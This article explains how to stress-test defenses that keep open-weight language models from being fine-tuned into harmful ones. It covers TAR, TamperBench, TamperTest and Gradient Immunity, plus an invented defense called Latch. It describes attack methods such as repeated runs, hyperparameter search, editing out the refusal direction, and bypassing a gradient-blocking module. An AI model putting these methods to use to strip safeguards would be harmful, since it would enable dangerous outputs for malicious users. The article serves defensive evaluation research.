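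The TL-15 rating for safes is a useful example because it specifies the tools and the time as well as the result. Qi and colleagues say designers can either test a general claim against the whole range of possible weight changes or state a narrower threat model and test thoroughly within it. A rating for a language model would have to list the permitted changes, the data and the computing budget. It would also have to specify how harmful the model must become to count as broken, and how much general ability it must keep.

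Designers usually measure an attack in training steps, which can make it sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead and plotting an attack's success against the total. The paper covers jailbreak prompts, where the compute used by different attacks can vary by orders of magnitude, but the same curve would suit fine-tuning. The curve would leave out the effort of finding data, which may be most of the attacker's work when a developer has filtered the dangerous material out of pretraining.

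### Repeating the attack and running it for longer

The easiest test is to rerun the same attack with the training examples in a different order, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise and TAR. A few failures are weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that works 45% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one test out of twenty. Twenty straight failures are much better evidence, but they are still consistent with a success rate of about 14%.

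Evaluations should report the worst run. Some defenses also use randomness, and *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that this can make them more vulnerable to persistent attackers and is often unnecessary.

Taking the best of many runs can also make an attack look stronger than it is. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will average 25%, but the best of twenty such models will score around 33% by luck. Retesting the winning model on new questions corrects for this. If the designers also report an average, Qi and colleagues want it to account for clusters of similar attacks.

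Training for longer can expose defenses that only delay an attack. The tester should keep training until the model's harmfulness stops rising, which in the experiments by Zloczower and colleagues took far longer than most designers had allowed. But harmfulness can also stop rising because the attack is stuck, as it was for a while against TAR. A late success may also be ordinary learning, because enough training on biology will teach biology to a model that never knew any. If a defense is said to remove knowledge, the tester needs a second baseline, a model trained without that knowledge, to tell whether the attack recovered the knowledge or taught it anew.

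### Changing how the attacker searches

Some defenses make the harmful loss very flat near the released weights, and others make it very steep. Either kind can stop an attack at one learning rate and fail at another, so the tester has to vary the learning rate and the optimizer. The tester also has to tune the attack on the undefended model in the same way. Otherwise the comparison may give a wrong estimate of how much the defense slows the attack.

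This search is never complete. Someone testing an image classifier has to make sure that gradients with respect to the pixels are informative. Rando and colleagues note that for fine-tuning, the gradients are with respect to the weights, often in a thousand times as many dimensions, and there are more settings to get wrong. Casper and colleagues add that nobody yet knows which combinations of settings a tester needs and which are redundant.

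Attacks without gradients avoid part of this problem. If editing out the refusal direction works, the tester need not worry about how well the fine-tuning was tuned. Trying the edit also takes fairly little compute. When Kuo and colleagues sampled twenty variants of it at random, they recovered on average about two-thirds of the full attack's success rate, for both 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. The share varied from 43% to 86%, so a small sample can still make a defense look considerably stronger than it is.

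A successful edit doesn't by itself show masking, so the tester also has to compare how much the defense weakens each kind of attack. A failed edit is little evidence of robustness if the model lacks the knowledge the attacker wants, because removing its refusal wouldn't provide that knowledge.

The edit is only one of many changes that need no harmful training data. People routinely prune models, store their weights at lower precision or merge them with other models, and each can weaken safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against attackers who make these changes deliberately.

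### Checking what is left in the model

Qi and colleagues also tested defenses by training the model on unrelated, harmless text. This can show that a defense only hid an ability, because the ability comes back. If it doesn't come back, that is weaker evidence that the ability is gone, since the training may not have disturbed whatever was hiding it.

The main risk is that the text is more closely related to the knowledge than it looks, or that it teaches the model to answer test questions better in general. A tester can check for both by training a model that never had the knowledge on the same text. If that model's score rises just as much, nothing has been recovered. A defense that protects refusals should again be compared with the undefended baseline, since harmless fine-tuning also weakens an undefended model's refusals.

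Each of these tests needs to measure general ability as well as harm. If an attack breaks the model, the model's useless answers can look like either successful protection or a successful attack. Rando and colleagues warn that many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it's harmless. They also describe a defense whose filter resembles the judge. Such a defense could get a nearly perfect score and still let through everything the judge would miss.

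TAR's multiple-choice scores did not reveal either the abilities the model had lost or the knowledge it still had. The tester should therefore measure several abilities before and after the attack, in more than one format, including some written answers.

### Explaining the defense and attacking the explanation

Designers should be able to explain why an attack fails, and the explanation should predict what would make the attack succeed. Qi and colleagues suspected that TAR relied on unstable first steps, so they knew which of thousands of possible settings to change.

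An explanation of why a defense works can fit the evidence and still be wrong, particularly if the new attack changes several things at once. Removing only the supposed cause helps test the explanation. If making the attack's first steps smaller does not, on its own, change the result, the protection comes from something else.

After that, someone should attack the defense with full knowledge of how it works, changing the goal of the search if necessary, as well as its settings. This is the strongest of these tests and the least standardized. It may fail because the attacker lacked skill or time. The effort needed to invent the attack also shouldn't count for much in the defense's favor, because only one person has to invent it.

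Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state plainly whether a defense is meant for accidental changes, a limited set of deliberate ones, or any attacker. They also recommend testing claims of adversarial robustness with attacks built for the particular defense, and using standardized evaluations with several seeds, several measures of safety and a wide range of tests of usefulness.

### An invented defense put through the tests

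Latch is an invented defense, and the numbers in this example are made up. It protects a language model's refusals, and its designers say it erases the model's ability to write harmful answers. They fine-tune the defended model on harmful examples for 500 steps, which takes 2 GPU-hours. It then answers 6% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

Suppose an attacker wants answers to at least half of the requests and will accept a loss of up to a tenth of the model's general ability. The undefended model reaches that point after 50 steps, or 0.2 GPU-hours. The table shows what happens as the tester tries other attacks:

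| Attack | Latch, GPU-hours | Undefended, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' attack, one run | Not reached | 0.2 | None |
| Same attack, repeated until a run succeeds | 13.3 | 0.2 | 67 |
| Same attack, run for longer | 8 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Best of 30 training settings | 1.2 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Editing out the refusal direction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Three of the twenty runs behind the second row succeeded (15%). Each run takes 2 GPU-hours, so an attacker can expect to use 13.3 GPU-hours per success. The model answered an average of only 15% of requests across the twenty runs, which the designers could have presented as a good result, but it answered 71% in the best run.

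In the seventeen failed runs, the model's score on general tests had dropped from 61% to 30%. The attack had broken the model, so Latch had not kept a working model safe. Gradients in the first few steps were hundreds of times their usual size, which suggested a gentler start. That start was among the 30 settings in the fourth row and succeeded every time. Trying all the settings took 60 GPU-hours, but only one person has to do it. The same search halved the compute needed to attack the undefended model. With the earlier figure for the undefended model, the ratio would have been 6 instead of 12.

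Training on cookery text raised the share of harmful requests that Latch answered from 2% to 35%, compared with a rise from 3% to 8% for the undefended model. Cookery text can't teach a model to write harmful answers, so Latch must still have had that ability, and its designers can't claim that the defense "erases" it.

How serious the last row is for Latch depends on the success rate the attacker wants. The edit got answers to 55% of requests with Latch and 88% without it. An informed attacker who wants at least 80% can combine the edit with a little gentle fine-tuning, which takes 0.4 GPU-hours and gets answers to 85%. On these results, Latch adds nothing against an attacker content with half the answers, and it multiplies the compute needed by at most four for one who wants 80%. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, the cost rises from $0.30 to $1.20.

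### TamperBench: the worst case for each model

Outside testing matters because developers rarely publish their own test results. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release.

Hossain and colleagues automated several of the tests above in TamperBench. For each pair of model and attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful without cutting more than a tenth from its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A grader rates each answer from 0 to 1 by whether it complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

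All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful examples framed as jailbreaks. It averaged 0.84 and plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so the choice between them made little difference once each had good settings. In a smaller test on bigger models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

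The limit on lost ability was necessary because, without it, the search for the most harmful version of one Qwen model reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The grader would have rated the resulting model as very harmful, though that model may have been too damaged to help anyone.

But the limit is relative to the model as released, so it doesn't count damage the defense caused. TAR's worst case was 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama model's, the clearest improvement among the released defenses. Before any attack, though, the model with TAR scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Roughly eight points of the difference came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

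TamperBench leaves gaps in testing for masking. Eight of its nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth disturbs the model's internal representations as it runs. None edits out the refusal direction. The benchmark adapts each attack's settings to each model but doesn't include a new attack designed for each defense. Its experiments also cover only defenses that protect refusals, mostly in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

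The scores measure how harmful a model became but not how much effort the attack took. Hossain and colleagues treat the average over all malicious attacks as a rough indication of how much searching an attacker would need. That is a reasonable stopgap, but it doesn't measure GPU-hours or data. Casper, one of TamperBench's designers, wrote with colleagues that neither an earlier version of it nor a similar toolkit fully dealt with the variety of attacks, their sensitivity to settings, or the many ways of measuring an attacker's effort.

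### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure a model repeatedly during fine-tuning instead of only at the end. At each step $t$, safety $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability $C(t)$ is its average score on three general tests. The overall score adds up their product over the whole attack:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\, C(t)\, dt$$

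The published scores are calculated with the attack's length set to 1. Suppose two models have a constant capability of 0.6, and fine-tuning lowers the safety of both from 0.7 to 0.3. If safety drops after 400 of 500 steps in one model and after 50 in the other, both get the same result on a test at the end, but their overall scores are 0.37 and 0.20. Multiplying safety by capability at each step also keeps a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and useful at another.

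TAR ranked last of eleven models on TamperTest. Its score is 0.145 in the main table and 0.161 in the text, and either score puts it last. Its safety was excellent, averaging 0.917 over the attack, but its average capability was only 0.144. This is the same kind of broken model as in the previous tests, and TamperTest detects it without a separate rule.

The formula is a flawed measure of tamper resistance, though, because an undefended model that knows more biology gets a lower safety score before anyone attacks it. If such a model scores $a$ on both biology and general questions, the product is $a(1-a)$. That is 0.24 at 40%, 0.25 at 50% and 0.16 at 80%, so a less capable model can score higher than a more capable one even though neither resists tampering. This may be why the Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.334, higher than both the 0.6-billion version (0.277) and the 4-billion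 one (0.284). Dahlgren and Muhamed take those results as a sign that tamper resistance is unrelated to size.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training, scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison scored 0.316. But the comparison was a Llama 3.1 model, changing one training setting moved that model's score by 0.022, and each test used only 100 questions.

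TamperTest doesn't measure the worst case either. It averages over four attacks, all using full fine-tuning at a single learning rate for 500 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that the ranking was fairly stable across the four, but attacks that similar would probably miss the same weaknesses. The most useful benchmark would combine TamperTest's record of the whole run with TamperBench's search over settings, and report the resources each attack requires.

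### Gradient Immunity and the attack it rules out

A defense can pass every test within its threat model if the threat model leaves out the attack that matters. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) inserts a small module after a model's last layer. (This Huang is not the designer of Vaccine.) The module returns its input almost unchanged, so the model's answers stay the same. But when someone trains the model on a harmful example, the module sets the gradient to zero, so the layers before it learn nothing.

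The module recognizes harmful examples with a fixed matrix $W$, which the developer builds from harmful text so that the activations $h$ on such text give an $hW$ close to zero. It blocks the gradient whenever

$$\frac{\|hW\|}{\|h\|} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold set before release. Suppose there are two activations and $W$ keeps only the second. A harmless example with activations (2, 2) has a ratio of 0.71 and passes. A harmful one with (2, 0.002) has a ratio of 0.001, and the module blocks it.

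The forward pass also uses $W$. The module multiplies $h$ by the number $hWh^\top$, then divides the result by the same number. For $h = (2, 2)$, that number is 4, so the activations become (8, 8) and then return to (2, 2).

Harmful fine-tuning raised an undefended Llama model's rate of harmful answers on one dataset from 1% to 74%, but with the module the rate stayed at 1%. Across two models and three datasets, the rates with the module were identical before and after the attack, because a model that receives no gradient doesn't change. On two of the datasets, the developers had built the module with the same 100 examples used for the attack. On the third, they had used some of the attacker's examples to build the module and the rest to set its threshold. On that dataset, the module blocked 21% of harmless examples for one model and 31% for the other.

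The threat model excludes any attacker who deletes, bypasses, replaces or separately retrains the module. An informed attacker would try these first against an ordinary open-weight release. Because the module's output equals its input, the attacker can compute the true gradient by treating the module's slope as 1. Athalye's group used the same substitution against filters on images in 2018.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this exclusion. They assume that the developer protects the module, perhaps by encrypting it or merging it with neighboring layers, and that removing it would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. They tried merging only as a preliminary check and did not test whether an attacker could undo it. A developer could instead keep the module on its own servers, but then users could not run the whole model themselves. Casper and colleagues don't count that as an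 open-weight release in the usual sense, and report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model.

The defense also has trouble with attacks that its threat model allows. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues continue training on text that they describe as harmless but unlike the text used to set the threshold. The module still blocked every harmful example after small updates, but it blocked none after large ones. They didn't go on to train on harmful examples, which the module would no longer have stopped after the large updates. The threat model lets the attacker choose both the data and the size of the updates, so it permits this two-stage attack, which would have been a more informative test.

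### What a certificate for weights would have to guarantee

Certified image classifiers come with a proof that no permitted change to the picture can alter the answer. For a language model's weights $\theta$, a comparable certificate would have to say that for every attack $A$,

$$\mathrm{cost}(A) \le B \quad\Rightarrow\quad H(A(\theta)) < h \ \text{ or }\ U(A(\theta)) < u$$

A defense is robust up to a budget $B$ if anyone who spends no more than $B$ ends up with a model whose harmfulness $H$ is below $h$ or whose usefulness $U$ is below $u$. The budget has to cover data as well as computing, and the attacks have to include weight edits, rewrites that leave the outputs unchanged, and methods nobody has invented yet. $B$ can't exceed the cost of getting an equally harmful model elsewhere, since an attacker may discard the released weights.

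Randomized smoothing can't protect a downloaded language model, because the defender has to run its majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and an attacker with the weights can skip that step. A defender could in principle prove that a model stays safe as long as its weights move less than some distance, but the attacker can move them further. Measuring how much harmful information remains in the model doesn't guarantee safety either, as Rosati and colleagues showed with their one-weight model.

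Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defenses while nobody can formally define what counts as harmful. In practice $H$ would be the verdict of an automated judge, so a proof would hold only for the judge's verdicts, even where they are wrong. Rando and colleagues recommend working on narrow problems with exact definitions, as image researchers did with small changes to pixels. They also report the counterargument that the field has skipped such toy problems because it is finally dealing with real attackers.

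One narrow problem would be to certify a model against plain gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$. If the slope of the harmful loss never exceeds $G$ anywhere the attack can reach, each step lowers the loss by at most $\eta G^2$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $G = 1$, an attacker needs at least 300 steps to lower the loss from 5 to 2.

The proof would be correct but would cover only one tool, and taking steps ten times as long would cut the guarantee to 30 steps. A developer could also get the certificate by making the loss flat around the released weights, much as defensive distillation did with image classifiers.
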